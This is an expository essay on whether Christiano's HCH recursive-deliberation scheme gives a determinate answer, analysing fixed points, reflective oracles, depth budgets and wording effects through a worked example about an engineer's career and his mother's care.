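# Does HCH give a determinate answer? Chance, wording, decomposition and starting conditions in idealized deliberation trees

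## What HCH is and what it leaves open

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies in the same way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the idea on 29 January 2016. The text is also on the forum LessWrong under his username, as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He offered it as a precise way to say what a person would conclude on ideal reflection. It is less clear whether HCH picks out one conclusion, because the definition omits several things that could change the answer.

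Christiano calls the person Hugh and gives him a question-answering machine. When Hugh types in a question, the machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. So the Hugh it imitates can also consult the machine, as can the Hugh imitated in answering him, and so on without end. Let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M. HCH is then a machine M such that M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q. Because M appears on both sides, the equation gives a condition the machine must meet but doesn't specify how to build it.

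HCH is easier to picture as a tree in which each node is one copy of Hugh working on one question. The topmost copy receives the root question, sends subquestions to nodes below it, reads their answers and returns its own answer, called the verdict.

Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* shows the motivation behind HCH. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather, the crew and congestion at the destination. The crew's competence depends on each member's competence, which depends on many psychological facts. Christiano wrote that it would be nice to learn the right answer to every related question first. He therefore defined his considered judgment about a question as the result of working on it for a few days, during which he could reason, program, run experiments, talk to people and consult an oracle that immediately returns his considered judgment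 about any other question.

By 2016 he claimed that HCH is easy to specify very precisely and that it was, for the time being, the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". He immediately added that it has plenty of problems. In a variant of the text, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he called it "a pretty problematic model" with few contenders. The procedure is precise and fits in a sentence, but a precise procedure need not have a precise result. For example, "toss a coin and do as it falls" is a precise procedure that doesn't determine what you will do.

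### Why alignment researchers wanted such a definition

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what humans want. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) mainly discuss aligning a system to one person's values, because the problem is already hard for a single person. Part of the difficulty is that people cannot write down what they want. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that many real tasks have objectives that are complex or hard to specify, and that using an easier substitute can lead to poor performance or misaligned behaviour. Humans can instead demonstrate the task or judge the results, but that fails once the task is too complicated for a human to evaluate directly.

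HCH provides a standard for those cases. If Hugh cannot judge a ten-thousand-page plan by reading it, the right judgment is the one he would reach if he could hand every part of the evaluation to a copy of himself. Christiano and his co-authors proposed a related, practical training method called Iterated Amplification, which builds up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems.

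Nobody can build HCH itself, because it would require unlimited copies of one person, but Christiano defined three variants that could be built. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A searches for the output that a human would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. In the third, traders in a market bet on what a human will say after consulting the market. Christiano warned against confusing HCHᴾ with P's prediction of HCH. HCHᴾ is easier to implement but will generally make worse predictions, because the human in it consults HCHᴾ, which can be wrong.

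Christiano hoped that these systems would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside them and would also follow the human's enlightened judgment, "as evaluated by HCH". He was not sure of either, and he saw a tension between them because a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable. HCH is thus the standard for judging systems that people might actually build, so if it has several verdicts on a question, "faithful to HCH" has several meanings for that question.

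### Weak and strong HCH

The 2016 post describes what later writers call weak HCH, in which a node receives a question, may send questions to nodes below it, and returns one answer. Strong HCH lets the copies hold conversations. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, explains the mechanism. A node can send a follow-up message to a copy it has already consulted. It can also pass another node a pointer, which is a reference to that copy or to a body of data too large to read. A pointer to a copy refers to its state at one moment, so a node can return to that state twice and ask different questions.

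*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes strong HCH more loosely, with copies that talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory. This matters for determinacy because the result can depend on which copy writes to the shared memory first, whereas Ought's pointers always lead back to the same frozen state. Many readers take plain "HCH" to mean the weak version, but Christiano came to mean the strong one.

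### One question through the tree

Suppose Hugh is a fifty-year-old structural engineer. His mother has Parkinson's disease and lives alone in another city. He asks, "Should I give up my career to care for my mother?"

The root node decides that it needs to know how her next five years would go with Hugh as her carer and how they would go with paid carers; what he would lose by leaving his work; and what he owes her. It sends each question to a separate copy, and each of those copies divides its question again:

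- The copy working on her next five years asks how fast the disease usually advances, and what she would want.
- The copy working on his losses asks how engineers fare when they return after a long absence, and how much of his contentment comes from his job.
- The copy working on what he owes her asks whether the promise he made at his father's funeral, to look after her, still binds him, and whether a parent who would refuse a sacrifice has any claim to it.

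The six copies at the bottom answer unaided. Every copy has Hugh's memories, so the one asked about the promise remembers making it. A copy knows what the others think only from the words it receives. Suppose the first pair replies that she will probably need constant help within four years and that she would hate to be the reason he stopped work. The second pair replies that few engineers of his age regain their position and that the job matters to him a great deal. The third pair replies that the promise binds him to see that she is well cared for, by whomever, and that her refusal weakens her claim without cancelling it. Each of the three copies in the middle condenses the replies it receives into a report. The copy at the root reads that she would be a little happier with him, that he would lose most of his career for good, and that he owes her good care and his company, and it answers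 "no".

Ten copies took part, and the answer depended heavily on how one promise was read. If the copy at the bottom had decided that Hugh promised to do the caring himself, the copy above it would have reported an obligation that nobody else could fulfil, and the root might well have returned "yes". Ought points out that, in general, an error at the top spoils the answer outright, and an error lower down can spoil it if the nodes that use the result are not careful enough. A poor division of the question can also spoil the answer.

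### What somebody must fix before the tree can run

Rafael Harth, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, observed that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the human and the time each copy has to think. Running the tree requires specifying more than these two.

- Hugh's starting state. "Hugh" could be the man on a quiet Sunday or the man on the evening after his mother's fall. Every copy in the tree inherits the mood, the recent memories and the tiredness of the chosen moment, so ten copies of a frightened Hugh do not correct one another's fear.
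- The wording of the root question. "Should I give up my career to care for my mother?" puts the loss first. "Should I look after my mother myself, now that she needs me?" describes the same decision, and could send the root node off to ask about her needs before it asks about his work. Whether long deliberation removes such effects of wording is an empirical matter.
- The time per node. Harth mentions an hour, Ought works with fifteen minutes, and *Implementing our considered judgment* allows a few days. In fifteen minutes the copy with the funeral promise may give his first reaction. In three days he may recall what his father had asked of him, and why.
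- The number of questions and the depth. Ought treats HCH as the limit in which the number of calls to Hugh has no bound; any finite version needs a cap and a rule for sharing out the budget. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per copy and a day for each. That comes to about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work. Christiano guessed, with the proviso that pointers might be necessary, that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", and conceded that most people are less optimistic. In the career tree, a cap at two levels means that one copy must guess what the mother wants; a deeper tree could go through twenty years of her remarks. A root node that spends most of its budget on the pension will get a careful answer about money and a hasty one about duty.
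- The instructions, and what each copy knows of its place. Ought suggests that a copy should "return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you". Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked whether a copy at a given level knows which level it is on, and Christiano's post does not settle it. A copy that sees only "How much of my contentment comes from my job?" may answer "nearly all of it". A copy that also sees the root question may feel ashamed of that answer and soften it.
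- The messages. In weak HCH, the copy with the question "What do I owe her?" cannot ask whether the alternative to his care is a good nursing home or nothing at all. It must guess, and the two guesses lead to different obligations. In strong HCH it can find out.
- Contact with the world. Ought thinks that searches of slowly changing sources such as Wikipedia do little harm, since every copy will find much the same thing. Conversation is harder to handle because each message alters the situation. If the copies may telephone Hugh's mother, the first call will affect what she tells the second caller. If they may not, the tree lacks the one witness to what she wants.
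- The finality of answers. In the basic scheme a node's work ends when it replies. Ought also considers trees in which copies can go back and revise, with each change passing to the nodes that relied on the old answer; somebody must then choose the order in which copies revisit the parts. The copy that dealt with duty might judge differently after learning how little chance Hugh has of regaining his position.

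HCH also needs a rule for how time passes while Hugh waits for a subtree to finish. He must not grow older or change his mind in the meantime, so in the ideal version, as Harth notes, time stops for him. For real workers, Ought saw only compromises. A worker who waits gets extra time to think, and a fresh worker who takes over lacks whatever the first had in mind but did not write down.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of Christiano's programme, complained of "a lot of free variables". He worried that no single setting of them makes the scheme work. The worry about determinacy arises in the opposite case, where many settings work tolerably well but give different answers.

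### Three ways to lack a single verdict

"HCH gives no determinate answer" can mean three different things, and a reply to one of them may leave the others standing.

It can mean that the equation M(Q) = H(Q, M) has no solution, or has several. If Hugh passes the career question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. If he reverses the machine's answer, neither answer satisfies it. Christiano granted in the comments that HCH has no unique definition when the queries are not well-founded, that is, when chains of questions can continue forever. The ten-copy tree avoids this problem because every chain in it ends.

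A tree that stops can still return different verdicts by chance. If the same Hugh is started twice with the same wording and the same limits, a copy might remember saying "I'll look after her" in one run and "I'll see that she's all right" in the other. If human memory and attention involve any real chance, perfect imitation reproduces that variation, so a perfect imitator of a man who would answer "yes" seven times in ten also answers "yes" seven times in ten. H(Q, M) then stands for a probability distribution over answers. Chance also affects Ought's proposal to store Hugh's answers and reuse them when a question recurs, which is meant purely to save labour. Reuse changes nothing if Hugh always answers alike, but if his answers vary, one unlucky answer about the promise reaches every branch that asks the same question.

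The remaining possibility arises even if every chain stops and chance plays no part. Two sensible people could write different specifications for Hugh. One picks the quiet Sunday, an hour per copy and the wording about giving up a career. The other picks the evening after the fall, a day per copy and the wording about looking after his mother. Each tree returns the same verdict on every run, but the two verdicts are opposite. The definition gives no basis for choosing either as Hugh's enlightened judgment.

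Faulty equations and chance both concern determinacy under a specification, which means whether the verdict follows once everything on the list is fixed. The clash between the Sunday tree and the evening tree concerns which specification to choose, and solving the other two problems doesn't settle that. For instance, a cap on depth prevents endless chains, but somebody has to choose the cap, and a tree with five levels may return "no" where a tree with six returns "yes".

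## The view that a full specification fixes the answer

Suppose we settle every item HCH leaves open: Hugh as he was on one particular Sunday, the exact wording of the question, an hour per copy, ten levels, and a page of instructions. On the most confident view of HCH, this specification determines the answer as the terms of a sum determine its total, even if we lack the resources to work it out. If Hugh's thinking involves chance, then on this view the specification determines the probability of each answer.

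Mathematics has many definitions of this kind. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the whole approach, gives the example of n, the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it. Still, n is either odd or even, and nobody can choose which. The prime number theorem also gives the approximate size of n without any counting. On this view, Hugh's verdict about his career is definite but impossible to compute in practice, like the parity of n, and an AI system that has to act on the verdict may need only a good estimate.

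### Christiano's 2012 definition of a utility

Christiano had offered a definition of this sort nearly four years before HCH. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) set out what he believed to be the first precise specification of a goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when a system pursues it without restrictions. In indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the designers of an AI system specify a process for finding out what is good instead of specifying it themselves, and the system goes by the result.

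Christiano's process begins with a record of what reached one person's senses and what they did in response. The definition uses the simplest mathematical model that fits the record as a stand-in for the person. It places this model in an imaginary environment with a very powerful computer and a great deal of time (centuries, according to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*). There the simulated person can study, calculate and reflect on what would be good. Whatever they finally output is the utility, which the AI system tries to maximize.

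The definition has a meaning even if nobody carries out these steps. In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that a system told to follow "the utility function that program X would output" doesn't have to run program X, only to reason about what it would probably output. Another replied that in practice the system might find no shortcut and use enormous resources on the calculation. That would be a serious drawback of the plan, but it wouldn't affect whether the output is definite.

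Christiano told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with the values he had defined, but that the definition was useful because it was exact enough to attract concrete objections. One objection was that minds are fragile, so a slightly faulty model of a person would produce nonsense. He answered that fragility makes the correct model easier to identify, because a slightly faulty one soon makes bad predictions and observation then rules it out.

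A harder objection concerns what the model should include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer hunger may be part of what makes people care about others, which is a reason to keep it in. Such choices could lead to very different utilities after centuries of simulated reflection, and the post concludes that the proposal hides decisions about values inside decisions about implementation. A defender of the full-specification view can accept all of this, because the view is only that the output follows once somebody has decided about hunger, and who may make that decision is a separate dispute.

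The view also doesn't imply that the answer is good. On this view, a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be just as definite as an economist's, but Christiano remarks in *Implementing our considered judgment* that it would probably be no better than the child's first reaction.

The 2012 proposal has an especially strong claim to determinacy because the imagined person's program takes no input. When one reader worried that the AI might influence the person to output a utility that is easy to maximise, another replied that the program should work this way and deliver its result blindly. A deterministic program with no input has at most one output, and it fails to produce one only if it runs forever, which a deadline prevents. The calculation runs in one direction, from the person to the utility, until the person simulates the AI, which some participants expected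 to happen eventually. Each would then be trying to predict the other.

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so its definition is an equation with HCH on both sides. An equation can be precise without having exactly one solution, since x² = 4 has two solutions and x = x + 1 has none.

### The universal answer

cousin_it raised this difficulty in the comments on the 2016 post. HCH is a fixed point of a process, he wrote, and the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same universal answer. Or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. He also asked whether a practical approximation to HCH, one that doesn't simulate a multitude of people, would arrive at the right fixed point.

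Christiano made his concession about queries that are not well-founded in reply to this comment. He added that specifying Hugh still leaves a class of solutions, and that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out. He would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

The career example shows how a universal answer, V, could satisfy the definition. The copy at the root asks what he owes his mother, receives V, and returns V because he has read it. The copy below him returned V for the same reason, after consulting another copy, and so on without end. Every copy does exactly what Hugh would do in his place, so the equation holds at every node. No copy composed V, since each got it from the one below, but the equation requires only that the answers be consistent with one another.

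Christiano had described the same case in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he called V a virus. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, partly because he can answer some questions directly and wouldn't respond to those with V. He was also unsure that any text has this power over its reader. His first reason rules out V as the answer to every question, but not as the answer to every question on which Hugh seeks help. The belief in God is harder to dismiss because it requires no hypnotic text, only that Hugh trusts his copies. He asks one of them, hears "yes, though I can't convey the proof", and passes that on.

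In a more ordinary case, Hugh wants to find out whether White wins from a given chess position. He can ask about each position that could follow, and so on until checkmate. But play can return to an earlier position. If Hugh ignores this, "White wins here" may depend on "White wins there", which depends on "White wins here". The equation holds whether both claims are true or both are false. Christiano noted that such a cycle could receive any value when the correct result is a draw.

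A practical system could also settle on a bad solution without any sign of error. The essay describes a predictor that learns from a log of questions and answers. It usually answers alone, but one time in a hundred the human works on the question with the predictor's help and adds the answer to the log. If the predictor gives V on hard questions, the human reads V when he consults it and writes V in the log. The prediction is then correct, as it would be for any solution of the equation.

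### The equation and its solutions

A small amount of mathematics shows how many solutions to expect. Start with a finite list of possible messages. Christiano's essay provides one by treating questions and answers as computer files of at most a gigabyte. A table T gives, for every question Q and every answer A, the probability T(A | Q) that the machine returns A. Let F(T) be the table that Hugh produces if he works on each question in turn and every reply he receives is a fresh draw from T. Hugh, his surroundings and his time limit stay the same throughout. In Christiano's picture the same two days unfold over and over, with a different question and a different machine. HCH is a table that solves

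T = F(T).

For a single yes-or-no question, the table reduces to one number, the probability p that the machine returns "yes". F maps p to the probability that Hugh says "yes" after consulting the machine.

For the Hugh who forwards every question and repeats the reply, F(p) = p, so every probability between a certain "no" and a certain "yes" is also a solution. The same is true of the whole table, so a machine that responds "Tuesday" to every question is as good a solution as any other. Even if this Hugh is specified down to the last neuron, the equation doesn't rule out any answer.

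The contrary Hugh reverses the machine's reply, so F(p) = 1 − p. The only solution to his equation is p = 1/2, which is a random answer rather than a certain "yes" or "no".

A finite tree of contrary Hughs would not return that 50/50 solution. If the bottom copy, with nobody to consult, says "yes", the copy above him says "no" and the next one up says "yes". The final answer therefore alternates as levels are added and never gets closer to 50/50. So "the solution of the equation" and "the result of an ever deeper tree" can differ, and anyone specifying HCH has to state which one they mean.

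A Hugh who asks the same question three times and goes with the majority falls between these cases. If each reply is "yes" with probability p, he says "yes" with probability F(p) = 3p² − 2p³, and the equation p = F(p) has three solutions: certain "no", certain "yes" and an even chance. The equation gives no basis for choosing between the two certain verdicts, even though his habit looks like a sensible precaution against a careless reply.

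### When a random solution must exist

*Implementing our considered judgment* says that at least one randomized solution always exists, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region of finite-dimensional space into itself maps at least one point to itself. With one yes-or-no question, the graph of F runs without a break from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where F(p) = p.

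The list of messages is finite and each row of a table consists of probabilities that sum to one, so the set of all such tables is a closed, bounded and convex region. F is continuous if Hugh sees only the replies themselves and can make no more than some fixed number of calls. The probability that he returns a given answer is then a sum of products of entries in T, so a small change in T causes only a small change in F(T). The number of calls is limited because Hugh works for only a few days on a computer of limited speed.

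Both conditions matter. Without a limit on the length of messages, there can be no solution. For example, Hugh might respond to a request for a number by asking the machine for one and adding 1. A solution would have to give zero no probability and give every other number the same probability as the one before it. Every number would then have probability zero, so the probabilities could not sum to 1. A length limit removes the paradox because Hugh must do something else when the machine gives him the largest number allowed. If he repeats that number, then always naming it is a solution.

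Continuity can fail if the machine shows Hugh its probabilities instead of a sample answer. Suppose he says "yes" exactly when the displayed probability of "yes" is below one half. Then F(p) = 1 for p below 1/2 and F(p) = 0 for any other p. F(p) never equals p, so there is no solution, random or otherwise.

Brouwer's theorem therefore gives the full-specification view only limited support. Under reasonable conditions, it guarantees that HCH has at least one solution, but not that it has only one. For the Hugh who forwards everything, every candidate is a solution.

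### Two ways to guarantee a single solution

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, has argued for scepticism about simply taking a fixed point. He thinks consistency should come about through sufficiently humanlike deliberation. He notes that an infinite HCH might be malign because it is "just some weird fixed point", and he suggests keeping the tree finite, either by giving every query a recursion budget or by stopping the tree at random with some probability. Each suggestion corresponds to a condition under which the equation provably has a single solution.

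Every question carries a budget, a whole number d, and a copy of Hugh who receives it may send out only questions with smaller budgets. Suppose that two tables, T and T′, both solve the equation. A copy with budget 0 must answer unaided, so his answer has the same probabilities whichever table the machine uses, and T and T′ agree there. Now suppose that they agree at every budget below d. A copy with budget d can reach only those entries, so the replies he receives have the same probabilities under T as under T′, and so does his answer. T and T′ therefore agree at d as well, and by induction they agree everywhere.

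Working upward from budget 0 in the same way also constructs the solution, so proving that a solution exists no longer requires Brouwer's theorem or a finite list of messages. The proof allows for chance in Hugh's thinking and doesn't require him to reason well.

This requires that the budget actually fall. If Hugh writes the number himself, he can receive a question with budget 5 and send one out with budget 7, so the machine has to enforce the rule. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* deals with the same loophole in a related setting, where a program can raise its own time limit exponentially each time it calls an oracle. Such a program could eventually simulate anything, and the remedy is to bound the whole chain of calls. For chess, a counter of remaining moves would be enough, since a position with forty moves left is a different question from the same position with thirty-eight.

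Instead of a budget, the other proof assumes that Hugh makes at most c calls on average, where c is below 1, whatever the question and whatever answers he receives. He therefore often answers without help. Suppose again that T and T′ are both solutions. Because T = F(T), a reply drawn from T has the same probabilities as the answer of another copy of Hugh who consults T. We can therefore replace the machine's replies with the answers of such copies, then replace the replies those copies receive, and so on for n levels. Doing the same for T′ gives two trees in which the same Hugh follows the same habits down to level n. At that level, one tree consults T and the other consults T′.

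If the same chance events occur in both trees, their verdicts can differ only when some question reaches level n. The expected number of questions is at most c at level 1, c² at level 2 and cⁿ at level n. The probability that any question reaches level n can't exceed the expected number of questions there, so the probabilities that T and T′ give to any answer differ by at most cⁿ. Since this holds for every n, and cⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, the two tables must be identical.

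The condition c < 1 can't be relaxed to c = 1 without a further assumption. The Hugh who forwards every question makes exactly one call each time, and every table solves his equation. The solution may still be unique when c = 1, as it is for the contrary Hugh, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

The condition for this guarantee severely limits the tree's average size. The expected number of nodes in the tree is at most 1 + c + c² + …, which equals 1/(1 − c). With c = 0.8, the average tree has at most five nodes. Even the ten-copy tree for Hugh's career violates the condition, because the root sends out three questions. For trees to average a billion nodes, roughly the size of the one cousin_it asked about, c would have to be at least 0.999999999. HCH therefore needs the budget to do the work of a civilisation.

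How well Demski's random stopping works depends on whether it stops individual calls or the whole tree. If the machine blocks each call independently and Hugh attempts ten calls per question, it must block more than nine in ten of them to bring c below 1. If a single random event halts the whole tree at some level, Hugh can make as many calls per question as he likes. Halting the whole tree amounts to choosing the depth budget at random, so the solution is a weighted average of the verdicts at each depth.

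Random stopping also gives the contrary Hugh a single definite distribution. If the tree has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each level and the bottom copy says "yes", the probability of a "yes" at the root is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. If the bottom copy says "no", it is 9/19, or about 47 per cent. Both are close to the 50/50 solution. The Hugh who forwards everything also gets a single solution, but a disappointing one, because the whole tree returns whatever an unaided Hugh would have said.

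Demski adds that finite trees better match what careful training by iterated amplification would produce. That method starts with a model of the unaided human, then repeatedly trains a new model of the human aided by the previous model. In the notation above, it computes T₀, F(T₀), F(F(T₀)) and so on, where T₀ is the table of unaided answers. After n rounds, the result is the verdict of a tree of depth n. An answer that no copy originated can't enter this sequence, but one that a copy writes near the bottom of the tree may still spread upward.

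The budget therefore repairs the definition, but somebody still has to choose its size, and adding or removing one level reverses the contrary Hugh's verdict. Real people are seldom so contrary, but it is easy to imagine a milder form of the habit. Hugh may know that he tends to exaggerate his duties. When a copy reports that he owes his mother everything, he may correct for the exaggeration without knowing that the copy has already done so. If his correction is large enough, the verdict can swing back and forth as the tree grows.

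### What reflective oracles add

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) contains the most developed mathematics of machines that consult machines like themselves. It starts from a puzzle about two players who can read each other's programs. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if the sides differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict perfectly, no outcome is consistent, because whichever player is about to lose would switch. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes.

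Their solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold p. The oracle returns 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent. An oracle that obeys these rules for every query is called reflective.

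Because a reflective oracle can randomize at a tie, it can handle a machine M that behaves much like the contrary Hugh. M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the reply. If the true probability were above one half, the oracle would return 1 and M would always output 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half fails in the same way. A probability of exactly one half is consistent, provided that the oracle answers this query 50/50. Randomizing also gives a solution for the Hugh who sees the machine's probabilities and says "yes" only when "yes" is the less likely answer. He had no solution because his rule jumped at one half. If he gets his information through a reflective oracle instead, one half is a tie, and the oracle can randomize its answers there.

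Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists for all such programs at once. Kakutani's theorem allows a function to have a range of permitted values at a point, as happens at a tie. *Bounded oracle induction* notes that Brouwer's theorem is a special case of it. A stronger form of the oracle also covers programs that may never halt, by giving whatever information about them is still meaningful. So HCH can have a consistent set of answers even when the copies ask about one another in circles and some chains of questions never end.

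There can be more than one such set. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and this time repeats the reply. The rules allow M to output 0 with certainty, 1 with certainty, or either with equal probability. M corresponds to the Hugh who forwards his question, so his case also has three solutions under the oracle's rules.

In the same paper, Fallenstein and colleagues prove a more general result about players who use the oracle to choose the action with the best consequences. Such players always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Many games have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road, for example, are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right, and a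 different oracle leads to each convention. Copies of Hugh can face the same situation if one plans the money, another plans the care, and each can ask what the other will assume. It may be equally consistent for both to plan for a nursing home or for both to plan for care at home, and a full description of Hugh doesn't determine which they will do.

Reflective oracles also overstate what HCH can compute. Demski notes that access to one amounts to logical omniscience, since a program can use it to get the output of any computation, however large. No tree of people with an hour each could match that, and he prefers to model HCH with a bounded version of the oracle. The bound limits what Hugh can find out, but he could still ask his own question again unless the bound also shrinks at each level of the tree.

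Someone who accepts that there are many solutions can still try to choose one by rule. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends reflective oracles beyond programs that output 0 or 1 and uses them to obtain limit-computable strategies. A program can approximate such a strategy by making successive guesses that converge on it, though it may never be able to tell how close it has come. A specification of HCH could name a program that approximates an oracle in this way and adopt the oracle its guesses converge on, which would give a unique result. But where Hugh's equation allows both "yes" and "no", the details of the program would decide between them, so two programmers who agreed about everything concerning Hugh could still get opposite answers.

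## The view that a distribution of answers is enough

If different wordings, or different programs for choosing a solution, lead to opposite verdicts for the same Hugh, one response is to treat HCH's output as a distribution instead of a single verdict. The distribution gives the probability of each possible answer over repeated runs, over reasonable specifications, or over both. Hugh can act on an answer that has almost all the probability, and if the probability is split, he learns that his own reflection does not settle the question.

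The view rests partly on a hope that reasonable specifications will mostly give the same answers once the copies have enough time and help, so that nobody has to choose between them. Its defenders are willing to tolerate any remaining disagreement. Evening has no exact starting minute, yet nine o'clock is clearly evening. Similarly, Hugh might reach different verdicts under different specifications about whether to leave his job, but conclude under all of them that his mother must not live alone without help. Leaving her without help would then be a mistake by any standard he could plausibly reach.

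He may also have good reason to trust each conflicting verdict more than his own snap judgement. A patient whose two specialists disagree may still do better with either specialist's treatment than with a guess.

### Yudkowsky's notion of spread

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) worked out a version of this idea twelve years before HCH. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the AI should act only to the extent that most people, extrapolated this way, would predictably want the same things.

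Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where someone's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. That figure could reflect quantum chance, a fixed fact that nobody knows, or a calculation that nobody can finish. In HCH, if the verdict under a specification is fixed but too hard to compute, any probability we assign to it measures our ignorance, as it would if we assigned a probability to a huge number being even. Only chance within the tree produces a real distribution of verdicts under that specification.

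One of Yudkowsky's examples shows the difference between uncertainty about a distribution and disagreement within it. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposition. Better prediction could narrow that range or raise the AI's confidence, but roughly a fifth of extrapolated humanity would still disagree.

He distinguished spread from "muddle", his term for self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. The contrary Hugh, who reverses whatever the machine tells him, has a similar problem, and running his tree more times wouldn't fix it.

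Yudkowsky advised leaving options open where the spread is large and requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves had an 80% probability of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent.

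Later in the same paper he had doubts about building these rules into the AI's starting design, because requiring broad agreement could make a bad design hard to replace. The rules are best read as suggestions for how to act on a distribution of answers.

They could also draw on a whole population, whereas HCH has only Hugh. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might predict some wishes of a population much more reliably than those of any single person. Running Hugh's tree a million times would measure the spread of its answers very accurately but wouldn't reduce it.

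### Two ways to reach fifty per cent

Suppose HCH receives the career question in two wordings, with everything else fixed. "Should I look after my mother myself, now that she needs me?" gives "yes" in 90% of runs. "Should I give up my career to care for my mother?" gives "yes" in 10%. If each wording is used in half the runs, the pooled figure is 50%. A single wording that gives "yes" in half of its runs also produces 50%, but for a different reason.

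The law of total variance separates the causes. Let X be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let S be the specification. Then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(E[X | S]).

E[Var(X | S)] is the average variance among runs that share a specification. Var(E[X | S]) is the variance of the average across specifications.

A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so each of Hugh's two wordings has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Their averages, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from the pooled average of 0.5, so the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16. The total is 0.25, of which 64% comes from the wording. The single wording that gives "yes" half the time also has a variance of 0.25, all of it within the specification. The Sunday tree and the evening tree described earlier each return the same verdict every time, and their verdicts are opposite, so all 0.25 is between specifications.

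The total variance adds nothing to the pooled figure, since any yes-or-no answer with a pooled figure of 50% has variance 0.25. How that variance divides between and within wordings shows Hugh what to investigate. If most of it lies between wordings, he can ask how "now that she needs me" affects his thinking and whether it should. If it all lies within one specification, there is no wording effect to find, and he may be torn.

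Measuring the split requires running each specification several times. One run per wording yields only a list of ones and zeros, from which we can't tell whether Hugh's answers vary by chance or because of the wording. Even ten runs per wording can mislead. If every wording gave "yes" half the time, the observed shares of "yes" would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so one wording could easily show 30% and another 70% by luck. With n runs per wording, the expected variance of the observed shares is the variance between wordings plus 1/n times the average variance within wordings. Estimating the effect of wording requires subtracting the second term.

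### Five ways to act on a distribution

Hugh needs a rule for turning a distribution of answers into a decision. Suppose he can keep his career and pay for carers, go part-time, or give up his career, and that each run scores these options out of ten. In 60% of runs, the scores are 10, 8 and 0. In the other 40%, they are 0, 7 and 10. Five simple rules give the following results.

| Rule | Result for Hugh |
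|---|---|
| Average the scores | Go part-time (7.6, against 6 for keeping his career and 4 for giving it up) |
| Follow the majority | Keep his career |
| Act only on unanimity | No choice |
| Satisfice: take an option that scores at least 6 in every run | Go part-time |
| Draw one run at random | A 60% chance of keeping his career and a 40% chance of giving it up |

Averaging uses the most information, but it requires a common scale. Suppose that two runs favour keeping the career by 1 point and a third favours giving it up by 3. The average favours giving it up. If we rescale each run's scores to span 0 to 1, the average favours keeping it. The numbers don't show whether the copy at the root of the third tree felt three times as strongly or just used bigger numbers. Copies of one man could set a common scale more easily than strangers could, by tying their scores to something they all remember,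 such as a good year at work. But copies in different runs may disagree about how much such a year is worth.

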